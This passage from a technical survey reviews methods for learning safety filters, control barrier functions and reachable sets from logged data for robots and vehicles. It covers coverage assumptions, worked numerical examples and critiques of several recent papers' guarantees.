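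Ranking by reward could make a wrong label especially harmful. Speeding usually increases reward, so a speeding run with a missing cost record is likely to rank among the best "safe" runs, and TraC will then train the policy to copy it. Even a correct label is coarse, because it applies to the whole run. If a car drives well for 300 steps and then crashes, training pushes the policy away from all 300 good actions as well. Desirable runs with the same actions counteract this, if the log contains any.

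### A few labels and many unlabelled states

In a recording of a crash, the last state is clearly unsafe, but the crash became unavoidable at some earlier moment that nobody marked. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels the collision as unsafe and every state in a collision-free run as safe. It leaves the nine time steps before each collision unlabelled and classifies them during training.

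The method learns a barrier B and an "actor" network trained to choose the safest action in each state. For each unlabelled state, it applies the actor's action to a model of the robot. It labels the state safe if B is positive at the next state and that next state also passes a familiarity test. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe. If a car is 10 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, even full braking leads to a state where a crash is still unavoidable, so the method should label the car's current state unsafe once the barrier is accurate near the wall.

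The unlabelled stretch has to start before the crash became unavoidable. If that car drove at the wall without braking, the crash became unavoidable 1.25 seconds before impact. The team's robot experiment used nine steps of 0.15 seconds, and those 1.35 seconds would be just long enough. At 30 m/s, the crash would become unavoidable almost 1.9 seconds before impact, so with nine steps the method would never examine the states where the boundary lies.

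The method can also make its own labelling errors. If B overestimates the safety of the next state, the method labels the current state "safe", and the error can spread back to earlier states. To reduce this risk, the team starts the automatic labelling only after a tenth of the training. The familiarity test is also meant to catch such errors. It uses two classifiers with different thresholds, both trained on the labelled states, and accepts a state only if both classify it as safe. But both classifiers can give the same high-confidence label to a state unlike any in their training data.

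For the main experiment, someone drove a wheeled robot by hand among pedestrians for 40 minutes, about 25 of which came from failed runs. In 30 test runs with moving pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 93.3% with the new barrier and 46.7% with a barrier trained in the standard way. Standard training requires every recorded action in a safe state to satisfy the barrier condition, which is poorly suited to this data because the driver was not always careful. Yu and colleagues require only the actor's safest action to satisfy it.

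The comparison with ordinary navigation software is much closer. The best such program succeeded in 86.7% of runs. It differed from the new method by two runs out of 30, which could easily be luck. All the new method's failures came from pedestrians who moved in ways that the data did not contain.

### Inferring what an expert avoids

Sometimes nobody can write down what counts as unsafe, but an expert can show the task done properly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares the expert's runs with what a controller would do if it optimized only for the task. If this controller always drives straight to the goal but the expert detours around an area in the middle, the detour suggests that something in that area is worth avoiding.

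The method needs the system's dynamics, the task-only controller (called the reference controller) and the demonstrations. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the reference controller, but block any action that leads to a state the current constraint forbids. At first the constraint forbids nothing.
2. Train a classifier to tell the simulated states from the expert's states. Its output should be near +1 on the simulated states and near −1 on the expert's.
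3. Use the classifier as the new constraint.

The program forbids states visited only by the simulated controller, so the next simulation has to avoid them. After the last round, the program simulates new runs, labels their states with the classifier and trains a barrier on these labels.

This approach handles gaps in the data better than density estimation does. Density estimation treats every gap as suspect, whereas this approach counts a gap against a state mainly when the reference controller would have gone there. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the demonstrations, an idealised version recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable.

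Yang and Sibai tested their barrier in four simulations. They compared it with other barriers, including the robust barrier of Lindemann and colleagues, which treats states at the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe, and one trained with the true safety labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | Edge of the data | Inferred constraint | True labels |
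|---|---|---|---|
| Point that can stop at once | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The inferred constraint did nearly as well as true labels on the first three systems, but not on the quadrotor. Part of that gap arose because the team saved time by using a coarse search over actions during training and training the barrier only once, at the end. Without these shortcuts, training took about a quarter longer and the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%.

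The tests were also favourable to the method. The "expert" was the same reference controller with a safety filter, so it left the direct route only for safety. A human driver might detour around a bumpy road, and the method would learn that the road is forbidden. Mistakes by the expert cause the opposite error. If a demonstration enters the hazard, the classifier learns to treat those states as permitted.

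The classifier's output also needs a cut-off between safe and unsafe, and a bad choice can ruin the barrier. The team used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems and suggests using validation data to find the best one.

### A value for safety

A safety value estimates what will happen after a state, so its correct value doesn't depend on how often that state appears in the log. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) learns such a value from the probability that the system avoids failure for many steps.

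Imagine a robot hand that holds a bowl either firmly or loosely. From a firm grip, there is an 80% chance that the grip is still firm one step later and a 20% chance that it has become loose. From a loose grip, the chances are 20% for firm, 50% for loose and 30% for a dropped bowl. Let φ be 1 for a firm grip, 0.5 for a loose one and 0 for a dropped bowl. The average φ one step later is then

- from a firm grip, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
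- from a loose grip, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

Both are 0.9 times the starting value, so φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9. In the long run, the chance that the hand still holds the bowl shrinks by 10% per step whether the grip starts firm or loose, but it is about half as large if the grip starts loose. These numbers would stay the same even if the log contained a thousand loose grips for every firm one.

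EigenSafe learns the eigenvalue λ and trains a network ψ(x, u) to have this property for states and actions. For each recorded step, it minimises the squared difference between λψ at the current state and action and ψ at the next, with ψ set to zero after a failure. A second term keeps the largest value of ψ at 1. In a fixed log, the next action is the demonstrator's, so ψ measures safety under the demonstrator's control. If the demonstrator is clumsy, ψ could be very low for a loose grip even if a better controller would recover.

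Jang and colleagues used the value to choose actions for a real robot arm that picks up a bowl of almonds and pours them into a pan. The data were 150 successful demonstrations and 203 that ended in a spill or collision. At each step, an imitation policy proposed 50 actions, and the program ranked them by ψ. Executing the tenth-best action worked best, and did better than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. Executing the top-ranked action worked less well, which the team attributes to the network being more likely to overestimate the values of unfamiliar actions. There were only 20 trials per setting, so small differences in these results mean little. In one recorded failure, the value dropped when the grip became unsteady, before any almonds spilled.

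The method can't work without recorded failures. If the log has none, ψ = 1 everywhere with λ = 1 fits the data perfectly, and every action looks equally safe. An unlabelled spill has a similar effect on the states that led to it. The team also acknowledges that the method may struggle to tell safe regions from regions with little data.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a safety value to train a diffusion policy. The engineer supplies a function h(x) that is positive when the system violates a requirement. The safety value Q_h(x, u) is the largest h from state x onward if the system takes action u and then acts to keep that maximum as low as possible. Its update is the same as that of the Lyapunov density model of Kang and colleagues, with the violation h in place of the unfamiliarity −log p. A dead end here is a state from which a violation is unavoidable, whether or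 not the data there are sparse.

The "score" in Safe Score Matching (SSM) also differs from the score of logged data. If some action can still keep the system safe, the policy learns to follow the gradient of the expected reward, but only among actions with Q_h ≤ 0. If no action can, it learns to follow −∇ᵤQ_h, towards the smallest predicted violation. Both directions come from value functions, so the 90% share in the hazard example would not affect them.

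SSM learns online, so its policy collects its own data by acting in the system instead of learning from a fixed log. The policy breaks the rules while it learns. In two simulated tasks with a speed limit, one running and one swimming, violations peaked within the first 100,000 of a million steps. By the end, SSM exceeded the limit on an average of 0.5 steps per episode in the swimming task and almost never in the running task. The four alternatives averaged between 6.5 and 392 steps. Two of them earned more reward than SSM in the swimming task. In the running task, SSM earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within a budget of 25 violations. For fixed logs, the closest earlier method is FISOR (2024), which imitates recorded actions, weighting them according to whether the state can still be kept safe.

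SSM doesn't need labels from a person, but its performance depends on how accurately it estimates Q_h. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, requiring it to be at most −ε instead of at most 0 rules out every unsafe action. Li and colleagues prove this but say that such an ε is hard to establish, and they kept the threshold at zero in their experiments.

### Safe actions that the data lack

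Relying on density also causes the reverse error, in which a controller avoids states that are safe but rare. The barrier based on the edge of the data, in the first row of the table of barriers, never caused a collision, but the point reached its goal in fewer than 10% of runs. That barrier classified part of the region the expert had driven through as unsafe. The inferred constraint led to a milder version of this error in the same test. All the demonstrations passed close to the obstacle, so the classifier also marked the empty space further away as forbidden.

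In normal operation this error wastes time or reduces reward, but it is more serious in an emergency. Suppose the drivers in a log never braked harder than 3 m/s², and a lorry pulls across the road 30 m ahead of a car going 20 m/s. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 25 m. A filter that permits only familiar actions limits the braking to 3 m/s², and the car hits the lorry at almost 15 m/s.

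Yu and colleagues' controller samples possible actions, discards those that lead to an unsafe or unfamiliar state, and returns an error if none are left. Their robot moved at no more than 0.22 m/s, so it could probably stop when this happened, but a car on a motorway would still need some action, even a bad one. SSM always provides an action because it continues to reduce the predicted violation when no safe action exists.

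An engineer who knows how the brakes work can exempt full braking from the familiarity test, as long as another check confirms that the car will stop in time. The engineer can also record emergency stops on a test track and add them to the log. A density threshold may still reject them, since a hundred stops of 2.5 seconds each, recorded ten times a second, make up only 0.025% of a log with ten million steps. Using distance to the nearest recorded point avoids this problem, because one nearby recording is enough to make an action familiar.

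## What the data must cover

The data must cover the situations a new controller will encounter, and even an enormous log can contain none of them. Recorded emergency stops, for example, help only if they resemble the emergencies the controller will meet. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning measure this mismatch with the ratio of how often the controller visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the log.

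### The ratio between visits and data

For a policy π, let d_π(x, u) be the share of its time that it spends in state x taking action u. (Most papers give later steps less weight.) Let p(x, u) be the same pair's share of the log. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C_π = max over (x, u) of d_π(x, u) / p(x, u)

Suppose a car comes to a junction, turns left or right, and then drives along the road it chose, so each run has two steps. In the log, 98% of the runs go left.

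| State and action | Share of the log | Policy that always turns left | Policy that always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Junction, turn right | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left road, drive on | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right road, drive on | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest ratio | | 1.02 | 50 |

The strongest assumption about a log is that every state-action pair makes up at least some minimum share of it. If a third road lies behind a locked gate, this log violates the assumption because it has no data from that road, even though no controller could reach it.

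All-policy concentrability is weaker because it requires only a limit on C_π that holds for every policy. The locked road no longer counts, and the limit here is 50. But if the car could also steer onto the verge of the left road, and no driver ever did, the coefficient would be infinite. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that some policy can reach almost every state-action pair in Go, so the two assumptions are nearly the same for that game.

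Single-policy concentrability, the weakest of the three, needs a limit for only one policy, usually the best one. If the best policy turns left, the coefficient is 1.02, and gaps in the log's coverage of the right road or the verge don't matter.

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) work out how much data this takes when there are finitely many states. With N recorded steps, the guaranteed limit on the gap between the learned policy and the best one is roughly proportional to √(C/N), where C is the best policy's coefficient. If turning right were best, the same guarantee would take about 49 times as much data. When C is almost exactly 1, meaning the log comes from an expert, the limit shrinks as 1/N, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times.

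Methods that follow a density gradient rely on single-policy coverage without saying so. Suh and colleagues note that raising the log-density along a plan lowers the cross-entropy between the planned state-action pairs and the log, which is one part of the average logarithm of the ratio:

E_π[log(d_π/p)] = E_π[log d_π] − E_π[log p]

Their planner therefore searches for a plan that the log covers, but such a plan may not exist. If no plan that completes the task stays near the data, the planner has to either give up on the task or move away from the data. The planner also uses an average, whereas C is a maximum. If a controller spends one step in a hundred in a situation where the ratio is 1,000, and the ratio is close to 1 everywhere else, the average logarithm rises by only about 0.07 while C is 1,000.

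### Partial coverage with a safety constraint

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) studies the case in which the log also records a safety signal. The learned policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the long-run average of that signal above a threshold.

A common approach raises or lowers a penalty according to how badly the current policy breaks the constraint. But the policies it tries may go where the log has no data, so their violations there can only be guessed. Ko and colleagues' algorithm, PDOCRL, instead learns the policy together with a weight for each recorded pair, meant to equal d_π/p. In the junction example, a weight of 1.02 on every left-turning step and 0 on every right-turning one makes the weighted average of the log equal to the average for the policy that turns left.

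With high probability, the result earns within ε of the best permitted reward and misses each safety threshold by at most ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to C/√n for n samples. In addition to single-policy coverage, the proof needs the following:

- The designer knows an upper limit on C.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin to spare (Slater's condition).
- The function classes can represent the values of every policy that the algorithm may try, and the correct weights for the best policy.
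- The samples are independent.

The limit on C has to come from outside the data, because the log can't show how often the best policy visits places that aren't in it. The condition on the function classes is also demanding, because it must hold for every candidate policy, even though the data have to cover only one. Better coverage would not remove the need to represent the weights. According to Che, there are problems in which the log covers every policy and the function class represents every policy's value, yet no algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of independent samples.

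The safety guarantee applies to a weighted average over time. Suppose the signal is 1 on every safe step and 0 otherwise, the threshold is 0.99, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. A policy that takes one unsafe step, a hundred steps into every run, averages 0.996 and passes. If the designer keeps the signal at 0 from the unsafe step onward, the same policy averages 0.63 and fails. Even then, a policy that takes an unsafe step at that point in only 2.7% of its runs would pass.

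Ko and colleagues also tested PDOCRL on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks from the DSRL benchmark. Its average cost was below the limit on every task, which was true of none of the seven comparison methods. However, its reward was 0.10 or less on four of the tasks, so some of that safety came from doing very little. Across all eight tasks, its average reward and average cost were both 0.30. On the same tasks, Gong and colleagues' trajectory classifier, TraC, averaged about twice that reward, and its average cost was also within the limit. The proof shows what is sufficient for learning in principle, but the experiments don't measure C, so they can't confirm that coverage explains the scores.

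### Samples close enough together

In a continuous state space, a controller almost never returns to exactly the same state, so proofs about barriers use the distance between states instead of a ratio. Robey and colleagues require the recorded states to be close enough that the barrier condition must also hold between them.

Take a recorded state xᵢ with action uᵢ. For any state x nearby, let

q(x) = ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)uᵢ] + γ(h(x))

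This is the left side of the barrier condition if the controller repeats the recorded action at x. Training makes q at least m at the recorded state, where m is a positive margin. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), then

q(x) ≥ m − L‖x − xᵢ‖

and the condition holds everywhere within m/L of xᵢ. Every state in the region must therefore be within that distance of a recorded one. A similar condition applies to the artificial points around the region, where h has to be negative.

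A smoother barrier or denser data helps, but scaling up h to enlarge the margin does not. If γ(h) = h, multiplying h by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so m/L stays the same.

In the team's two-dimensional test, every state in the region was within about 0.017 of a recorded one, and m was 0.01. q could therefore change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance at a state that only just met the margin. The team checked this for every recorded point, using the local value of L.

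Even then, the barrier didn't certify everything that the data covered. The function h has to fall from positive to negative without becoming too steep, which takes some distance. The recorded states and their surroundings formed a ring with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, but the certified ring ran only from about 0.23 to 0.40, roughly half the area.

As with the grids for reachability, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 divides a box with sides of length 1 into 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. Each cell also becomes harder to cover because its corners are farther from a sample in the middle, 0.07 away in two dimensions and 0.12 in six.

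Trajectories fill such a grid inefficiently, because one run straight across the box passes through only one row of cells. Filling the grid would take 10 runs in two dimensions and 100,000 in six. Robey and colleagues argue that demonstrations reduce this problem in practice, since an expert uses only part of the state space. This is plausible, but it also limits the resulting region to that part.

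Their six-dimensional test with two aircraft shows how hard it becomes to check the proof's conditions. They trained a neural network on runs from 400 random starting points, and the aircraft avoided each other from every start they tried. But they report no check of the conditions for this test. The check needs an upper limit on how fast the network's gradient changes, and the only general method they knew of was to estimate that limit from samples after training, which can miss the point where the gradient changes fastest.

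### How far from the data a model holds

The same inequality gives the earlier limit on a learned dynamics model's error. With e(x) for the error at x (a state and action combined), x_c for the nearest recorded point and L_e for the most that the error can change per unit of distance, it reads

e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + L_e ‖x − x_c‖

Suh and colleagues want this in terms of their smoothed distance d_σ, which is built from half the squared distance. Since ‖x − x_c‖ = √2 · √(½‖x − x_c‖²), a factor of √2 appears. The soft minimum is at most σ² log N below the true one, so adding that amount keeps the bound valid:

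e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + √2 L_e √(d_σ(x)² + σ² log N − C)

Here C is the constant in the definition of d_σ, not a concentrability coefficient. The bound also appears in print with L_e under the root, as √(2L_e), but the derivation in the paper's appendix gives √2 · L_e. With L_e under the root, the bound would allow half the correct amount of extra error for L_e = 4 and twice the correct amount for L_e = 0.25.

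Smoothing makes the bound looser. An isolated recorded point is at distance zero from the data, but with a million points and σ = 0.1, the formula allows as much extra error there as a distance of 0.53 would. Lowering σ to 0.01 reduces this distance to 0.053.

With the plain distance, an engineer can solve the inequality to find how dense the data must be. If L_e = 2 and the task allows 0.1 of extra error, every state-action pair that the controller uses must be within 0.05 of a recorded one. The data must be this dense only where the new controller operates, so this is again single-policy coverage, measured by a distance instead of a ratio.

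### What demonstrations cannot reveal

More demonstrations of the same kind can leave the same gaps in the data. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) work out which parts of a hazard can be proved unsafe from good demonstrations. Their method uses unusually favourable information: the dynamics, the limits on the actions, and the cost the demonstrator was trying to minimise.

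As in Yang and Sibai's method, a detour is evidence of a hazard. If the demonstrator is optimal, any route that does better on the demonstrator's objective and obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. To find such routes, the program starts from the demonstration and changes it in a random direction by a random amount, keeping the route physically possible and better than the demonstration on that objective. It then repeats this step from the new route.

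It then divides the space into cells and looks for maps of safe and unsafe cells that fit the demonstrations. A map fits if every cell on a demonstration is safe and every route that scores better on the demonstrator's objective contains at least one unsafe cell. A cell is certainly unsafe if every map that fits marks it unsafe.

A single route that scores better than the demonstration gives little information about where the danger is. If the route has 12 states and only the first and last are known to be safe, it shows only that at least one of the other ten is unsafe, which rules out at most one in 1,024 of the possible maps of safe and unsafe states. If the program changes only one state of the demonstration, the new state must be the unsafe one, which rules out half the maps.

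If the system moves at most Δx between recorded steps, demonstrations can prove only that states within Δx of the hazard's edge are unsafe. Roughly, this is because proving a state unsafe requires a route that is better than the demonstrated one under the task's objective and whose other states are all safe, which puts the state one step from a safe one. For a round pond with a radius of 5 m and a vehicle that moves 2 m per step, at most the outer 2 m of the pond, or 64% of its area, can be proved unsafe. If the vehicle moves 0.2 m per step, the share is at most about 8%, and in continuous time only the edge can be proved unsafe.

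This is less bad for a safety filter than it sounds, because a vehicle can't reach the middle of the pond without crossing the outer part. Parts of the edge that no demonstration reveals are a more serious problem. If demonstrations minimize route length, a straight one has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence about what lies on either side. For example, driving straight past a cliff produces the same recording as driving straight through a field.

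Demonstrations reveal less about what is unsafe when the demonstrators are imperfect. Suppose someone takes a 110 m route round the pond. If this is the shortest safe route, every shorter one is unsafe. If it may be up to 10% longer than necessary, only routes shorter than 100 m are certainly unsafe, and a 105 m route could be safe. Chou and colleagues can assign such routes a probability of being unsafe, but they must make an assumption about how careless demonstrators tend to be.

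A method that learns only a density doesn't know the cost, so it can't even make the argument about cheaper routes.

### Count runs, not steps

Many of these guarantees assume independent samples, but successive states in a recording depend on each other. To estimate how often a controller enters a region, an engineer should count runs, not states, because each run gives only one observation of whether the controller enters it.

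Suppose 300 independent runs never enter a region. If the chance of entering it were p per run, the chance of seeing no visits would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so with 95% confidence the true chance is below about 1% per run. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no visits.

Counting steps instead of runs can make the same data look far more convincing. If each run has 1,000 steps, the log contains 300,000 states, none of them in the region. If these states were independent samples, they would suggest that the system spends less than 0.001% of its time there. But if a run that enters the region usually stays for 500 steps, the data are consistent with nearly 0.5%, 500 times as much.

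The runs have to be independent too. Three hundred trips by one driver in the same dry week contain little evidence about rain.

It also matters that the engineer picks the region before looking at the log. If each run presents one of 1,000 equally likely kinds of situation, then after 300 runs at least 700 kinds have never occurred, and each of them passes the 1% test. Yet the next run has about a 74% chance of presenting a kind that isn't in the log.

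The 1% figure applies only to the old controller, and a new one might enter the region on every run. If the concentrability coefficient is C, the new controller's share of time in any region is at most C times the log's share. With C = 50, a region that takes up 1% of the old controller's time could take up half of the new one's. Because the log has no data from the region, it can't be used to check whether 50 is the right value.

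Dependence between steps can also help. The negative result Che reports for logs that cover every policy applies to independent samples. If the log contains whole trajectories instead, and the value functions are linear in known features, an algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data.

### Adding and removing data

The most direct remedy is to record more data where the log has little, but that means running the machine there, which can be risky. One way to limit the risk is to start from actions known to be safe and extend them a little at a time.

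In the earlier log, a car 10 m from a wall at 12.5 m/s stops with 23 cm to spare. Suppose the engineer knows that, near this speed, each extra metre per second adds at most 2 m to the stopping distance. The car can then safely go 0.23/2, or about 0.12 m/s, faster on the next run. It stops with 5 cm to spare on that run, which allows another 0.025 m/s. Further runs chosen this way approach the true limit of about 12.65 m/s without passing it.

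This depends on the 2 m figure being right. If the engineer had assumed 1 m, the second run would have started at 12.73 m/s and hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The engineer has to get the slope from knowledge of the machine, because there are no runs beyond the limit yet. Chou and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier safe exploration methods, some of which assume such a limit while others can still enter unsafe states.

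The demonstrators' actions also matter. Robey and colleagues advise experts to show how to move away from danger. A recorded action that moves the system quickly back into the safe region satisfies the barrier condition by a wide margin, so it provides evidence about a larger set of nearby states. A log of smooth driving down the middle of the lane contains few such actions. Machines with stronger brakes or motors have an advantage because they can turn back more sharply.

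Engineers can also use the margins to find recordings that weaken a barrier. For each recorded state, they compute q(xᵢ) − Lε, where ε is the greatest distance from any state in the region to its nearest recording. If the value is negative, the proof fails around that state. If the recorded action was good, more recordings nearby may raise the value enough for the proof to hold. If the driver was careless, a better demonstration from the same state could replace the recording. Deleting the state is riskier, because the runs that lead up to it may then have no way to stay inside the region.

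Deleting common data to balance a log can make its coverage look better than it is. In a junction log of 10,000 runs, 200 go right. If we keep those and only 200 of the runs that go left, the coefficient C of the policy that always turns right falls from 50 to 2. The number of steps, N, also falls, from 20,000 to 800, so C/N and the guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues stay the same. The bound of Ko and colleagues grows with C/√n, where n is the number of runs, so it becomes five times smaller, even though the balanced log has no new data about the right road. Their bound is probably too loose for logs in which the useful data are rare.

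## Deciding where the learned region ends

Even when a log covers a task well, the learned score doesn't determine where the familiar region ends. In the log of car speeds with mean 10 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, the score is −1 at 14 m/s, two standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.5 m/s, the score would be −1 at 10.25 m/s, an ordinary speed only half a standard deviation above the mean.

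### Adding up the score along a path

Adding up the score along a path from a to b gives the difference in log-density between the two points:

log p(b) − log p(a) = ∫ s(x) · dx

The integral of −(v − 10)/4 from 10 to 14 m/s is −2, so the density at 14 m/s is about 0.14 (exp(−2)) times the density at 10 m/s. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio.

This relative density still needs a cut-off, and the share of the data above a given cut-off depends on the number of dimensions. If one variable follows a bell curve, about 95% of the data have at least 0.14 times the peak density. With ten such variables, all independent, only about 5% do.

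Integrating a learned score between two points can also give different density ratios along different paths. Suppose the true score in a plane is (−x, −y), and a network's output adds a small rotation, 0.1 × (−y, x). Integrating from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by moving right and then up gives a density ratio of 0.41, while moving up and then right gives 0.33. The true ratio is 0.37. An energy network like NEAR's avoids this problem, though its values may still be wrong.

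A diffusion model has learned the score at every noise level, so it can provide the density itself. Start at x₀ and follow dx/dσ = −σ s(x, σ) until the noise level is so high that the distribution is practically a known Gaussian. Then

log p(x₀) = log p_max(x_max) − ∫ σ tr(∇s) dσ

This is the same trace that made Hyvärinen's objective slow to compute. For a 1,024-pixel image and 50 noise levels, calculating it exactly takes about 51,000 passes through the network. A random estimate takes much less computation but is noisy.

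Methods therefore differ in how much density estimation they can avoid. A planner that only follows the gradient never needs a level, but a filter must at least rank states by familiarity.

### A threshold from ranks

Once an engineer has such a ranking, they can set the cut-off using calibration states, which are held out of training. The engineer picks any measure of unfamiliarity, such as the distance to the nearest recorded state, and computes it for each calibration state. With 99 calibration states and a permitted error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest value.

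The reason is simple. If the next state comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. (This ignores ties, which can only lower the probability.)

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a single set. By this formula, the engineer in this example can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 9%. To be equally confident that it is below 5%, the engineer would have to use the 98th smallest value.

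The rule's guarantee holds for any measure, even a useless one. If every state were given a random number, the threshold would still accept 95% of new states from the same source, but it would also accept 95% of all other states. How much unfamiliar territory the region includes depends on the choice of measure, not on the guarantee.

### Reachable sets from denoising error

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, apply this kind of calibration to reachable sets. A system's reachable set at a given time contains every state it could be in by then, given its possible starting states and inputs. Their method has four steps:

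1. Simulate many independent runs from random starting states with random inputs, and use 60% of the runs for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.
2. Train one network to predict the noise added to a state, with the time in the run as an extra input.
3. For each calibration state, add known noise and measure the squared error of the network's prediction. States unlike the training data tend to give larger errors.
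4. At each time step, try 2,000 possible thresholds and keep the smallest one that passes a statistical test of the share of states it misses.

In the experiments, the region is guaranteed, with at least 80% confidence, to miss no more than 0.1% of the system's states at any time step. The confidence level is the probability, over random draws of the calibration data, that this bound holds.

Huang and colleagues link the denoising error to the density by proving that, for a perfect network, the error summed over all noise levels with particular weights matches a known bound on the log-likelihood, apart from a small term and a constant. But their experiments use only the three lowest of the 1,000 noise levels, and weight them equally because the theoretical weights gave a much looser region.

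At low noise, the error depends on the slope and curvature of the log-density, not its height. Within a separate cluster, the error, like the score, therefore does not depend on the cluster's share of the data. This suits a reachable set, which includes rare states as well as common ones.

The first test system was a forced Duffing oscillator, whose two-dimensional states form thin, separate filaments over time. The team measured the area shared by the predicted and reference sets as a fraction of the area covered by at least one of them. With a million runs, this overlap was 0.887 for the diffusion model, 0.689 for a normalising flow and 0.381 for a method based on polynomials. The diffusion model missed 0.08% of states, and its miss rate stayed below 0.1% in all 500 repeats of the calibration.

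With only ten training runs, the overlap fell to 0.07, so the predicted region had roughly 14 times the correct area. The miss rate was still 0.08%. This matches the theory, in which a poor network raises the threshold and enlarges the region but does not increase the miss rate.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the region is used. If an engineer wants to know whether a machine could ever reach a hazard, the dangerous error is missing a state. If a filter uses the region to keep a controller near its data, the dangerous error is accepting a state the system never visited, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often that happens.

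The second system was a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state. Huang and colleagues looked only at its horizontal position and height after five seconds. The overlap was 0.827, compared with 0.583 for the polynomial method. Because the region doesn't include velocity, a filter using it couldn't distinguish a hovering drone from one diving toward the ground at the same height.

The third was a simulated chemical reaction on a 64 × 64 grid, with two concentrations in each cell, so each state has 8,192 numbers. The team added noise to real states and counted how many stayed inside the region. The share fell from 100% to zero when the noise reached around 1% of the normal variation. With a variational autoencoder, another generative model, it stayed above 99% until the noise reached 4%. However, independent noise in 8,192 numbers is fairly easy to detect, and a small change in one corner of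 the grid might not be.

The calibration set for the reaction also looks too small for the stated guarantee. Of the 10,000 runs, 2,000 are left for calibration, and the test at each of the 50 time steps may wrongly pass a threshold with a probability of at most 0.2/50, or 0.4%. But a threshold that really missed 0.1% of states would miss none of the 2,000 calibration states 13.5% of the time. So even a threshold that misses no calibration states fails the test, which would need about 5,500 calibration runs. Pooling the time steps would give 100,000 states, but the proof requires independent states, and states from the same run aren't independent. The region may still be good, since it missed only 0.008% of the test states.

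### Certifying with the training data

Holding data back for calibration leaves less for training. Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, uses the same data for both. It starts with an initial design, such as a region, and finds the data point it handles worst. It adds that point to an initially empty training list, refits the design on the list, and repeats. It stops when the design handles every point not on the list.

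The fewer points the list contains, the stronger the guarantee. If k of N points end up on it, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that the design fails on a new point is at most the ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(δ/N) Σₘ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^(−(N − m)) = 1

where m runs from k to N − 1 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With 500 points, 10 of them on the list and 99% confidence, this works out to about 4.9%.

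Holding back 100 of the 500 points as an ordinary test set would give a bound of 4.5% if the design handled all 100 and 6.5% if it failed on one. Pick-to-Learn's bound is therefore not always tighter. However, Pick-to-Learn can search all 500 points for difficult cases, an advantage that matters most when data are scarce.

The proof holds for any learning method, but it assumes independent data points. With trajectory data, each point should be a whole run, and the property to certify could be that the run never leaves the region.

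### Safe sets from uncertain dynamics

The guarantees so far in this section concern whether a state is familiar from the data. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety directly, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability without known dynamics. The engineer must still specify which states count as failures.

The reachability calculation uses the dynamics only through the Hamiltonian,

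H(x, p) = maxᵤ p · f(x, u)

where p is the gradient of the safety value. H is the fastest rate at which any action can raise that value. Oh and colleagues replace it with a cautious estimate. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, gives a mean prediction μ of the dynamics and a covariance Σ that grows away from the recorded points. The estimate is

maxᵤ [ p · μ(x, u) − β √(pᵀΣ(x, u)p) ]

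so an action counts as helpful only if it still helps under a pessimistic guess about its effect.

The factor β sets how pessimistic the calculation is, and one way to choose it is to apply the rank rule again. The program draws random dynamics functions that agree with the data and finds the largest error of each, relative to Σ, over the grid used in the calculation. With 99 draws and a 5% error rate, β is the 95th smallest of these maxima. The computed set then has at least a 95% probability of lying inside the true safe set, as calculated on the same grid.

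That probability assumes that the real dynamics are a typical draw from the Gaussian process. With the kernels that Oh and colleagues use, random draws are smooth functions, with essentially no chance of a sudden jump. If the data surround a pit like the one in Suh and colleagues' experiment, the process may assign low uncertainty to the dynamics inside it. The method also assumes noise-free measurements of the state's rate of change.

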